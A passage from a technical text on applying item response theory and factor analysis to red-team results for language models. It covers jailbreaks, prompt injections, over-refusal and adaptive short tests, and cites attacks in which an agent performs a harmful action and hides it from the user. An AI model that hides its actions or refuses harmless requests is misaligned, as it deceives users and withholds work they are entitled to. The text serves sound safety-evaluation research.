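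The table gives the attack's chance of success under each rule, with every a and b equal to 1 and d = 2 in the compensatory model.

| Traits of the target | Any weakness is enough | Traits offset each other | Attack must pass both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| (3, −1) | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Uneven robustness hurts a model when an attack can succeed through any one weakness, and helps when one strong defence can stop the attack. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues mostly fits the second case, because an attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps assumes that the defences fail independently given the model's traits. If the same wording fools both a content filter and the model behind it, the attack's success rate will be higher than the product.

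Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a single parameter, τ, to cover the range from full compensation to a rule where only the weakest ability counts. They first calculate a margin for each trait, the ability minus the demand. The model at (3, −1) has margins of 2 and −2. With τ near 0, the formula averages them, and the model resists 50% of the time. With τ = 1 it resists 21%, and as τ grows the figure falls towards 12%, the chance given by the worse margin alone. A negative τ, which Prunty and colleagues don't use, would move the result towards the better margin, as layered defences require.

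The evidence on which rule fits language models comes from ordinary tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* predicted the successes of 15 models by averaging their chances of success on each demand. A mean between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean, which penalises low values moderately, had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.741 for the arithmetic mean and 0.738 for the geometric mean. This suggests partial compensation, but the differences are small.

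Choosing the wrong rule matters most for models that are strong on one trait and weak on another. Tamano and colleagues note that compensatory and non-compensatory models fit non-compensatory data about equally well on average, especially when the skills are correlated. But the compensatory fit underestimates the stronger skill of someone with uneven skills. By symmetry, if attacks must pass both defences, the compensatory fit will overestimate the model's weaker trait, which is the more dangerous mistake for a red team.

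Often the data can support only the compensatory model. The physics study tried a non-compensatory version with twice as many parameters, and the fit did not converge. The choice of model makes no difference for attacks that load on a single trait, so a red team can avoid much of the problem by including many of them.

### Exploratory and confirmatory fits

In an exploratory fit, every attack may load on every trait, and the analyst interprets the traits afterwards. In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides in advance which attacks load on which traits and sets the other loadings to zero, which also fixes the axes. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular knowledge test, prefers the confirmatory approach because exploratory traits are a product of the analysis, whereas a loading pattern chosen beforehand can fail to fit the data.

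Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared the two approaches on 398 HarmBench prompts and 81 models. One confirmatory fit had a trait for each form of prompt: direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Another had a trait for each of seven types of harm. They hid a fifth of the responses and measured the log-loss, the average negative log of the probability given to each hidden outcome, so lower is better.

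| Fit | Traits | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 3 | 0.284 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 10 | 0.284 |
| Confirmatory 2PL, by form of prompt | 3 | 0.258 |
| Confirmatory 2PL, by type of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The confirmatory fits predicted best, with far fewer parameters than the exploratory ones. The three traits were clearly related. Direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues note that reproducing a protected text depends largely on having memorised it, so part of what looks like a second kind of refusal may reflect how much the models have memorised. Without the copyright prompts, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

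The exploratory results are little evidence of how many traits there are. The three-trait confirmatory model is a special case of the three-trait exploratory model, so the exploratory model should fit the training data at least as well if properly optimised. We worked out the fits from the published AIC values and found that the exploratory model fit less well, and that going from two traits to ten did not improve the fit. Either the software did not find the best solution or its priors prevented a closer fit. The one-trait 2PL had a similar problem. Its log-loss was 0.470, much worse than that of the simpler Rasch model.

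An exploratory fit also needs more models than most red teams have. With two traits, each attack has two loadings and an intercept, and 13 models provide only 13 results (or sets of repeated tries) for each attack to estimate them from. A confirmatory fit that assigns each attack to one trait needs no more parameters per attack than the ordinary 2PL. With 250 attacks for each trait, it can estimate every model's traits fairly precisely, but how distinct the traits are remains uncertain. If two traits correlate at 0.7 among 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.90, even if the analyst knows every model's traits exactly.

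### A general trait and traits for attack types

In the same notation, the bifactor model has a general trait, θ₀, and a trait for each type of attack, θₖ:

P(resist) = σ(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − d).

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used this form for six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. The analyst usually requires the traits to be uncorrelated, so that θₖ describes only what the general trait does not account for.

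Models A and B from the transfer example also fit this form. Both have θ₀ = 1. A scores 1 on the role-play trait and −1 on the hidden-instruction trait, and B has the reverse. A negative score on a type trait doesn't mean the model is weak against that type. A model with θ₀ = 3 and −1 on the role-play trait would resist role-play exactly as well as A.

The bifactor model suits a red team that wants one overall estimate plus a warning about unusual weaknesses. It needs several different attacks of each type and preferably at least three types. With only two types, the evidence for a general trait is largely the association between them.

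Hardy and colleagues also tried a more flexible version in which the benchmark traits could correlate. It reproduced the correlations between items best, with an RMSEA of 0.04 compared with 0.05 for the ordinary bifactor model. But on data left out of the fit, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary bifactor model. A good fit combined with poor prediction is usually a sign of overfitting.

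They also shuffled the labels that assigned items to benchmarks, keeping the number of items per benchmark the same, and refitted the models. The flexible models still fitted well. A red team could run the same check. If a model with traits for "role-play" and "hidden instructions" fits just as well after the team shuffles those labels, its good fit is not evidence that the labels describe real traits.

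Overfitting can also develop gradually, as it did when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added traits one at a time. Their largest fit had about 25,000 parameters for 134 models. The table shows how much each extra trait raised the log-likelihood.

| Trait added | Gain on the data used for fitting | Gain on held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 17,995 | 14,718 |
| Third | 11,297 | 6,794 |
| Fourth | 7,396 | 2,286 |

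About 82% of the second trait's gain carried over to new models, but only 31% of the fourth's.

### Model families as a rival explanation

Extra traits aren't the only way to explain why related models fall to the same attacks. The analyst can keep one trait and add a term, u, for each combination of model family and attack type:

P(resist) = σ(a(θ − b) + u).

If u is negative for Gemini models and one jailbreak template, all Gemini models resist that template less well than their general robustness predicts. This is a form of differential item functioning (DIF), in which an attack's difficulty differs between equally robust models from different groups.

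Hardy and colleagues used a different kind of family effect. Their analysis included a shift in traits shared by all models from the same leaderboard contributor, so that related models weren't counted as independent evidence. In a one-trait model, this shift changes a family's robustness to every type of attack, so it can't explain why the family is weak against one type in particular.

Traits and family terms can account for the same results. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models on a single HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 prompts still worked differently on the two groups. When they matched the models separately on each of the three forms of prompt, only one did. The apparent developer effect could therefore be a difference in traits. But Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate scores come from the same prompts and can absorb real differences between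 developers.

A red team can test whether a role-play trait captures more than family membership by hiding results selectively. It could first hide one Claude model's results on role-play attacks. A family term predicts them from the other Claude models' role-play results, and the trait predicts them from that model's own results on other attacks that load on the trait. The team could then hide the role-play results of every Claude model, which leaves the family term without the data it needs. If the trait still predicts well, it captures more than family membership. This test needs at least two models from each of several families.

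In TRAP, GPT-5 and Claude had high overlap. A family effect is unlikely to explain this, because the two models come from different developers and GPT-5 had less overlap with GPT-OSS-120B, which is also from OpenAI.

### Choosing traits in advance

For a red team that tests both chatbots and agents, three plausible traits are refusal of harmful requests, instruction priority (following the user over text found in a document or web page) and general capability. The table shows one way to specify them. A plus or minus sign gives the expected direction of a loading, a zero means the loading is fixed at zero, and a question mark means it is estimated from the data with no expected direction.

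| Attack or control task | Refusal | Instruction priority | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | + | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless but unwanted instruction on a web page | 0 | + | ? |
| Harmful instruction on a web page | + | + | ? |
| Harmful request in cipher | + | 0 | − |
| Harmless message in cipher | 0 | 0 | + |

Measuring instruction priority requires planted instructions that are harmless in themselves, like TRAP's buttons. A model might ignore harmful ones simply because it refuses harmful requests. The harmless tasks that check whether a model understands an attack's format can also measure capability. The capability loading on web-page attacks could be positive or negative, because a more capable agent is more likely to reach the planted text but may also be better at recognising it as a trick.

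The additive formula is only an approximation for ciphers, because failing to read the request works like an extra defence. If a model decodes 40% of enciphered requests and complies with half of those, the ASR is 20%. If its successor decodes 90% and still complies with half of those, the ASR is 45%. A single scale would record this as a large loss of robustness.

The specification works only if the attacks differ in which traits they test. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 cognitive capabilities and had two language models rate how much each test item demanded of each one. They dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed. They then merged the other 16 into eight, because items that demanded one capability tended to demand several others. Similarly, if every planted instruction in a red team's table is also harmful, the team can't use the table to distinguish refusal from instruction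 priority.

A table of results can support only a limited number of traits, even when the traits are set in advance. *Beyond Scores* (2026) fixed which of 35 mathematical abilities each question required, then estimated all 35 for 41 language models. The 35 abilities have 595 correlations among them, and 41 models provide little evidence about which abilities are separate.

Stanford AIMS Lab proposes a broader split, with one trait for standard ability and one for adversarial robustness. Ordinary questions would load mainly on the first and attacks mainly on the second. It demonstrates this with data simulated from two weakly correlated traits, so the simulation assumes the separation it shows. The chapter also cites adversarial filtering, where researchers select questions that a particular model gets wrong. Those questions are harder, but answering them is a different task from resisting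 a jailbreak.

The chapter treats the correlation between the two traits as an empirical question. Measuring it would require running the same models on both ordinary benchmarks and attacks, and the result will depend on which models are in the sample. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had better safety training, so the traits could correlate strongly across several years of releases but hardly at all among models released in the same month.

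## What dimension tests on AI benchmarks have found

Studies of ordinary AI benchmarks usually find one dominant factor, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Studies of safety benchmarks disagree. One concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional, while another found three factors. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests and models they used.

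### One large factor in capability tests

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used public results for more than 5,000 language models on six benchmarks, covering science questions, school maths, expert knowledge, common misconceptions and two kinds of everyday reasoning. Fitting a separate item response model to each benchmark gave each language model six ability estimates. In a factor analysis of these estimates, one factor captured 79.3% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.791 for MMLU, the test of expert knowledge, to 0.965 for WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

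*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The paper treats this as a weakness of current testing because it suggests that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

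The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one "general capability" scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies the 2PL to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation on average (average R² of 0.81).

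That shows one number can predict much of a model's performance, but the method assumes a single dimension and doesn't test for others. The prediction errors suggest at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

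Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for such patterns in the same kind of data. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second was borderline when compared with random data. It combined high scores on agent tasks with low scores on vision and advanced maths, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The exact size of these components is uncertain because the analysis filled in missing scores from similar models.

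Even metabench looks less one-dimensional when analysed question by question. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used 858 of its questions and described three factors: quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense, and resistance to common misconceptions. This is compatible with the single factor Kipnis and colleagues found. If models that are better at one of these skills tend to be better at the other two, a factor analysis of benchmark-level abilities can summarise all three with one large factor, leaving their differences in the remaining 21% of the variance. But the three factors closely follow the boundaries between benchmarks, so they could partly reflect differences in question format.

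The mix of tests also affects which factors a study finds. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. One found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while the other found only a general factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that are not diverse enough. If a set has ten maths tests and one vision test, vision can hardly form its own factor, however distinct it is.

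### Why unrelated skills can produce one factor

A large general factor doesn't prove that the benchmarks draw on a common ability. Suppose developers work separately on ten unrelated skills, and all ten improve at the same pace. Each model's score on a skill is the sum of a part that depends on the model's release date and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. If the models span several years, the date part might have a standard deviation of 2. Any two skills then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the first component accounts for 82% of the variance.

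Suppose the analyst instead uses only models released within a few months of each other, so the date part has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the first component's share to 28%, even though the skills are equally unrelated in both cases.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. The median rank correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73, and it is only slightly lower across categories (0.68) than within them (0.79). But one benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test.

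In its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so developers can only improve everything together. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and developers work on all of them because their customers want them all. Both worlds would produce roughly similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced maths.

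Model size could produce a general factor in the same way as release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for parameter count. Kearns's alternative statistical model lets size influence several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it did better than ordinary factor analysis on indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. A factor driven by size is still useful for predicting scores, but it is little help in predicting whether two models of the same size will have the same strengths.

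The same could happen with attacks. If developers train each new generation of models against every known type of attack, robustness to all of them will rise together, even if each type needs its own defence. A single scale would then rank models from different generations well, but it could be badly wrong about a model whose developer neglected one type. A red team can check for this by repeating the analysis on models released around the same time, or by including release date in the statistical model, as Kearns did with size.

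Another difficulty is that many of the models in the metabench data are fine-tuned versions of others. The data covered 6,875 models uploaded by 1,355 leaderboard users. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to testing "several batches of clones". They found that keeping only each user's latest model barely changed the distribution of scores, but they did not check whether the single factor would still appear.

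### The case for one safety factor

Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis on their multilingual table of harmful prompts before fitting a single θ. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above their threshold of 3. They concluded that safety is primarily unidimensional and that models refuse different types of harm through a largely shared mechanism.

Their residual correlations support this. After they fitted the model, prompts in the same harm category had an average residual correlation of 0.027, compared with 0.004 for prompts in different categories. Separate traits for categories such as weapons and fraud would therefore explain little more, at least on average.

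The eigenvalue ratio is weaker evidence. In a long test with two equally common types of prompt, each depending on its own trait, the ratio is roughly (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the traits. Two traits that correlate at 0.76 would also give a ratio of 7.37, even though they would rank about 22% of model pairs differently.

The configurations also disagreed about which types of harm were hardest to refuse. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on the 18 harm categories with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), and found a value of 0.465. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between two configurations. Under the Rasch model, the categories should have the same order for every configuration, apart from chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because each configuration gave more than a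 thousand responses per category on average. Some of the disagreement could come from prompts that differ in discrimination. Some models were also least safe in English and others in Swahili or Javanese, so Zhang and colleagues added a term for each combination of model and language.

On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline. But they sent each of the 3,080 prompts only once, and their simulation had shown that single samples can badly obscure a single trait. The lower ratio could therefore be due to noise, and repeating the prompts would show whether it is.

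### The case for three

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose eight benchmarks that cover more than refusals. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark to estimate each model's ability, then ran a factor analysis on the eight ability estimates for each of 134 models. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
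| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
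| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Text matching | Contextual harm |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%. They chose three because the third factor raised the explained variance to 77% and the CFI from 0.88 to 0.97.

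The refusal factor describes a trade-off in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless ones. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

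Models' abilities on AHB and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56, although the factors these benchmarks belong to, refusal strictness and truthfulness, are almost unrelated. At least one of the two benchmarks must therefore depend on something besides its factor.

Two of the groupings are also odd. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it grouped with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusals, but it grouped with TruthfulQA. One possible explanation is the scoring method. Text matching scored both AdvBench and the health benchmark, which make up the contextual-harm group, while language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal group. Scoring errors common to AdvBench and the health benchmark could have created or strengthened the contextual-harm factor. This explanation works less well for Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, which had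 different judges. Rescoring the AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge would be an easy way to test whether contextual harm is a separate ability.

### The same data, item by item

The factor analysis of eight abilities assumes that each prompt depends only on the ability its benchmark measures. If some HarmBench prompts also measured truthfulness, the HarmBench estimate would mix two abilities and could distort the factors. The exploratory MIRT fits by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not make this assumption because they work directly with 5,055 prompts.

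The probabilities in the last column are geometric means that follow from the log-likelihoods.

| Traits | BIC (lower is better) | Probability given to held-out results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582,104 | 66.0% |
| 2 | 570,869 | 67.4% |
| 3 | 573,025 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 582,976 | 68.4% |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two traits but can't cleanly decide between two and three. The second trait is therefore much better supported than the third, which is also the most open to doubt because of the judges.

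The one-trait fit already captured the refusal trade-off, with average loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. A single scale can therefore represent tests of both refusal and over-refusal, even though they reward opposite behaviour, if it allows negative discriminations.

### Why both studies can be right

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. A factor analysis can find a trait only if some of the tests depend on it. Zhang and colleagues used only harmful requests, so they could not have found a truthfulness trait or distinguished a model that recognises harm from one that refuses anything suspicious.

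Over-refusal also helps distinguish the third factor, contextual harm. The refusal benchmarks showed a trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard, but AdvBench and Health-ORSC did not. Without OR-Bench-Hard, the contextual-harm factor would have been harder to tell apart from the refusal factor.

In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a narrower set of tests comes closer to measuring one dimension. Across five harm benchmarks, the average correlation between abilities was 0.57, so the first principal component of those five must account for at least (1 + 4 × 0.57)/5, or 66%, of their variance. One factor explained only 47% across all eight benchmarks, although the two percentages come from slightly different methods.

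The studies also tested different sets of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 134 separately listed models, ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of only 16 models, so their results can reveal only traits on which those 16 differ.

A few unusual models may also have shaped the first factor. Eight of the 61 configurations came from two Grok models that ran without a reasoning step. Their average θ was −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole table. If a small group fails much more often than the rest on nearly every prompt, the gap can produce a dominant factor even if the other models differ in several ways. When Zhang and colleagues refitted their IRT model with one setting per model, the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the estimates of θ are stable, but it isn't a new test of dimensionality. Recalculating the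 eigenvalues without the Grok models would be more informative.

Whether a study analyses individual responses or benchmark averages probably matters less. Zhang and colleagues worked with individual responses, where chance accounts for much of the variation. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most of that noise, which makes small differences between benchmarks easier to see. It also preserves the effects of anything that all the prompts in a benchmark share, such as a judge or a format, and hides traits that vary within the benchmark. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found more than one trait when they analysed individual responses, so averaging alone did not create the second trait.

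Stricter thresholds alone don't explain the difference in findings either. In the analysis of eight benchmarks, the first factor explained 47% of the variance and the second added 22 percentage points. These figures are not eigenvalues, but their ratio of about 2 suggests that the table would have failed the test Zhang and colleagues used.

Refusal of openly harmful requests seems close to one-dimensional, but safety in the broader sense does not. Even the claim about refusal needs some caution, because when Stewart and colleagues separated direct and contextual requests on HarmBench, the two were closely related but not interchangeable.

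### Refusal directions

Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence from inside language models. As a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in the numbers. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing how far the internal state lies along a single direction changes whether the model refuses. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues extended the idea across languages in 2026.

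Zhang and colleagues mention work by Wenbo Pan and colleagues (2025) and by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) that identifies weaker, secondary directions. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the finding of a single direction, since one direction could account for most refusals while others matter for particular types of harm. Zhang and colleagues take the single direction as independent support for their single factor, and suggest that the secondary directions may correspond to small gaps in specific harm categories.

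A direction inside a model is part of how that model produces a refusal, while a factor summarises how models differ from one another. The number of directions inside a model does not determine the number of factors across models, or vice versa.

Suppose every model refuses when activity along its one refusal direction exceeds 1. In model A, a role-play attack produces activity of 1.5 and an instruction hidden in a web page produces 0.5. In model B, the figures are reversed. A therefore resists only the role-play attack, and B resists only the hidden instruction. Fitting a table of results from many models like these would require two traits, although each model has only one refusal direction.

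Separate mechanisms can also appear as a single factor. A model might use separate directions to refuse weapons requests and fraud requests. If developers who train their models thoroughly to refuse one kind of request also do so for the other, refusals of both will rise and fall together across models, and factor analysis will yield one factor. A mechanism that worked identically in every model would produce no factor, because it would create no differences between models.

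The evidence on refusal directions makes a shared factor more plausible. If all refusals pass through one mechanism, a developer who strengthens it may improve resistance to many types of attack at once. To connect the two kinds of evidence properly, researchers could measure how strongly each attack activates the refusal direction in many models. They could then check whether that activation predicts which attacks succeed, and whether models differ in it along one dimension or several. This would require access to the models' internal states, so researchers outside the companies could do it only with open models.

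### Varied attacks on varied models

Neither safety study ran each of a varied set of attack methods against each of a varied set of models. Zhang and colleagues varied the language and the type of harm, but used no elaborate jailbreaks. Of the eight benchmarks Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the closest to such a test was the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), which tests whether models stay safe when the style of a request changes. It grouped with HarmBench, which is weak evidence that resisting changes of style may not be a separate trait. None of the eight covered planted instructions that an agent reads while it works. The two studies therefore can't show whether resisting role-play, optimised strings and prompt injections is one skill or several.

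Some existing tables come closer to what a dimension test needs. The jailbreak data that Angell and colleagues used to study transfer have the right shape. With the 20 models as columns, they would provide more than 10,000 rows for estimating the correlations between models. But the models come from only three families, so a second factor might just separate one family from the others. For prompt injections, the closest table is the set of reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, although it includes only attacks that had already succeeded at least once.

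Analysing the two tables separately could show whether jailbreaks and injections each have a single dimension, but not whether they share the same one, because that depends on how the same models rank on both. To test that, a red team would need to run both kinds of attack on one set of models, with several methods of each kind and the same judge throughout. Including models from the same period with different safety training would help most, because a general rise in robustness between generations could otherwise make two separate skills look like one.

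## Using the fitted parameters on red-team data

A red team can use the fitted parameters to rank models, predict how a new model will perform, shorten its tests and spot unusual results. Ranking models mainly requires their θ values, which a few hundred attacks can estimate well. Most of the other uses also depend on each attack's difficulty (b) and discrimination (a), which are much less certain when few models have been tested.

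### Ranking models

When every model has faced the same attacks, a Rasch fit ranks the models in the same order as their attack success rates (ASRs). The two rankings can differ if the models faced different attacks, or if a two-parameter fit (2PL) gives some attacks more weight. Either way, each robustness estimate θ needs an uncertainty interval, especially near the top of the scale.

Stronger attacks help a team distinguish very robust models more than a different score does. Suppose two models face the same 200 attacks, all with difficulty b = 0, and one resists 98% of them and the other 99%. Their robustness estimates θ are 3.89 and 4.60, with standard errors of 0.51 and 0.71, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.0 to 2.4. If the attacks had b = 4.25 instead, they would succeed about 59% of the time against the first model and 41% against the second, and the interval would run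 from 0.3 to 1.1.

Rankings by θ and by success rate can also differ because θ measures something narrower than the success rate does. When Zhang and colleagues ranked their 61 model configurations both ways, the rankings correlated at 0.81, and 43% of the configurations moved by at least ten places, even though all of them had faced the same prompts. In that fit, θ is robustness in English, with separate adjustments for other languages, while the success rate pools all ten languages. Within any one language, the two rankings agreed much more closely.

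A single θ can also hide a serious weakness. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attack methods on ten models with the same software and judge. GPT-OSS-120B was the most robust on average, with an ASR of 9%. Half the methods never worked on it, but one worked 82% of the time and another 51%. A ranking should therefore list the attack types that work best against each model beside its θ.

### Predicting results for a new model

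To predict how a new model will do, the red team runs a few attacks with known parameters on it and finds the θ that best fits the results. The item response formula then gives each remaining attack's chance of success. Averaging those chances over the attacks that beat an older model predicts the transfer rate from the older model to the new one.

These predictions are rough at first. If the new model resists eight of ten attacks with b = 0, its maximum-likelihood θ is 1.39, with a standard error of 0.79. An attack with b = 2 would then have a 65% chance of success, but the 95% interval runs from 28% to 90%.

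Overall scores are easier to predict than single results. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's score on a full benchmark by combining its actual results on a few questions with the predicted probabilities for the rest. Because the predictions will be biased if the IRT model is wrong, the paper also mixes in the plain average of the actual results, with more weight as the number of answered questions grows.

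In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), Helm, Liu and Yang compared this kind of prediction with several alternatives on 79 models. They fitted a Rasch model to 50 of them, sent a few random prompts to each of the other 29, and predicted each one's ASR over all 2,622 prompts. They repeated this for 200 random splits of the models.

One alternative was the new model's ASR on the few prompts it had received, and another was the average ASR of other models from the same provider. For the third, which used similarity in behaviour, Helm and colleagues converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured how far apart the models' responses were, and predicted a new model's ASR from its position among the earlier models.

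With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model predicted better than similarity alone. Similarity helped most with five prompts or fewer. Combining Rasch, similarity and the new model's own ASR worked best among the methods that used the prompts. With five prompts, the combination was off by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for Rasch alone. Those errors were measured with a simple judge that counted nearly any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The combination also did best when a language model was the judge.

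The choice of method mattered less as the number of prompts grew. When Helm and colleagues combined only similarity and the new model's own ASR, the best weight on the ASR rose from 17% with one prompt to 84% with fifty. They also found that harmless prompts were about as useful for measuring similarity as a typical category of harmful ones. A team could therefore get a first estimate of a model's vulnerability without sending it harmful prompts, although they would learn little from it about any particular attack.

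IRT predictions of individual results should be compared with a simple baseline, each attack's average success rate on earlier models. When Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of their results, the full IRT model predicted them with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for each prompt's average in the same language. When they hid every result from one family of models, the averages did better, with 0.86 compared with 0.83 for IRT. IRT can't place a new family on the scale without any results from it, but a few test attacks on the new model would provide them.

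### Item information

A short test should use the attacks that reveal the most about θ. Let x be 1 if the model resists an attack and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one result is

x·log P + (1 − x)·log(1 − P),

where P = σ(a(θ − b)). Its slope as θ changes simplifies to a(x − P). If the slope is usually close to zero, the result barely favours one θ over another. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. Since the average of (x − P)² is P(1 − P), the information is

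I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

It is highest when P is one half, which happens at θ = b, and there it equals a²/4.

An adaptive test uses this formula to choose the next attack. Suppose the current estimate for a model is θ = 1, with a standard error of 0.6, and four attacks remain.

| Attack | a | b | Chance of resisting | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.42 |
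| 3 | 2 | −1 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |

The test selects attack 2. Its difficulty is further from the model's θ than attack 1's, but its higher discrimination outweighs this. The attack is expected to succeed, so success lowers the estimate of θ only to about 0.9, whereas resistance would raise it to about 1.5. The software then recalculates the information for the other three attacks, and attack 1 comes next in either case. The test can stop after a fixed number of attacks or once the standard error is small enough.

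The formula squares a, so errors in estimating a have a large effect. At θ = b, an attack whose true a is 1 but whose estimate is 2 appears to give four times as much information as it really does. Choosing the attacks with the highest information tends to select these overestimates. With a dozen models, a team should use a strong prior on a or choose attacks by difficulty alone.

### From tinyBenchmarks to Fluid Benchmarking

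Maia Polo and colleagues used IRT to build fixed short tests. They grouped questions with similar parameters, chose one to represent each group and weighted it by the group's size. About 100 questions were enough to estimate a model's score on each full test, including MMLU with its roughly 14,000 questions, to within about 2 percentage points on average. The method also worked on models newer than those used to fit the parameters. A first adaptive version gave better estimates but took more than five minutes to run.

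Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built their method around adaptive question selection in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a 2PL to the results of 102 language models, then used it to test six others at dozens of points during their training. To see which part of the method helped, they compared it with two baselines that used random questions, one scored by accuracy and the other by IRT.

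The table shows two kinds of error, and lower is better for both. Rank error is how far a model's predicted rank was from its actual rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much the score varied from one point in training to the next.

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
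| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, IRT | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, adaptive selection barely improved the ranks but halved the fluctuation. A model in training goes from near-random output to competence, so no fixed set of questions suits every stage. The released models that a red team compares may be much closer in ability, so red teams may gain less from adaptive selection.

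Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. The same selection can be a drawback for a red team, since an attack that exploits an unusual weakness can also have low discrimination, and an adaptive test would skip it.

### Short safety tests

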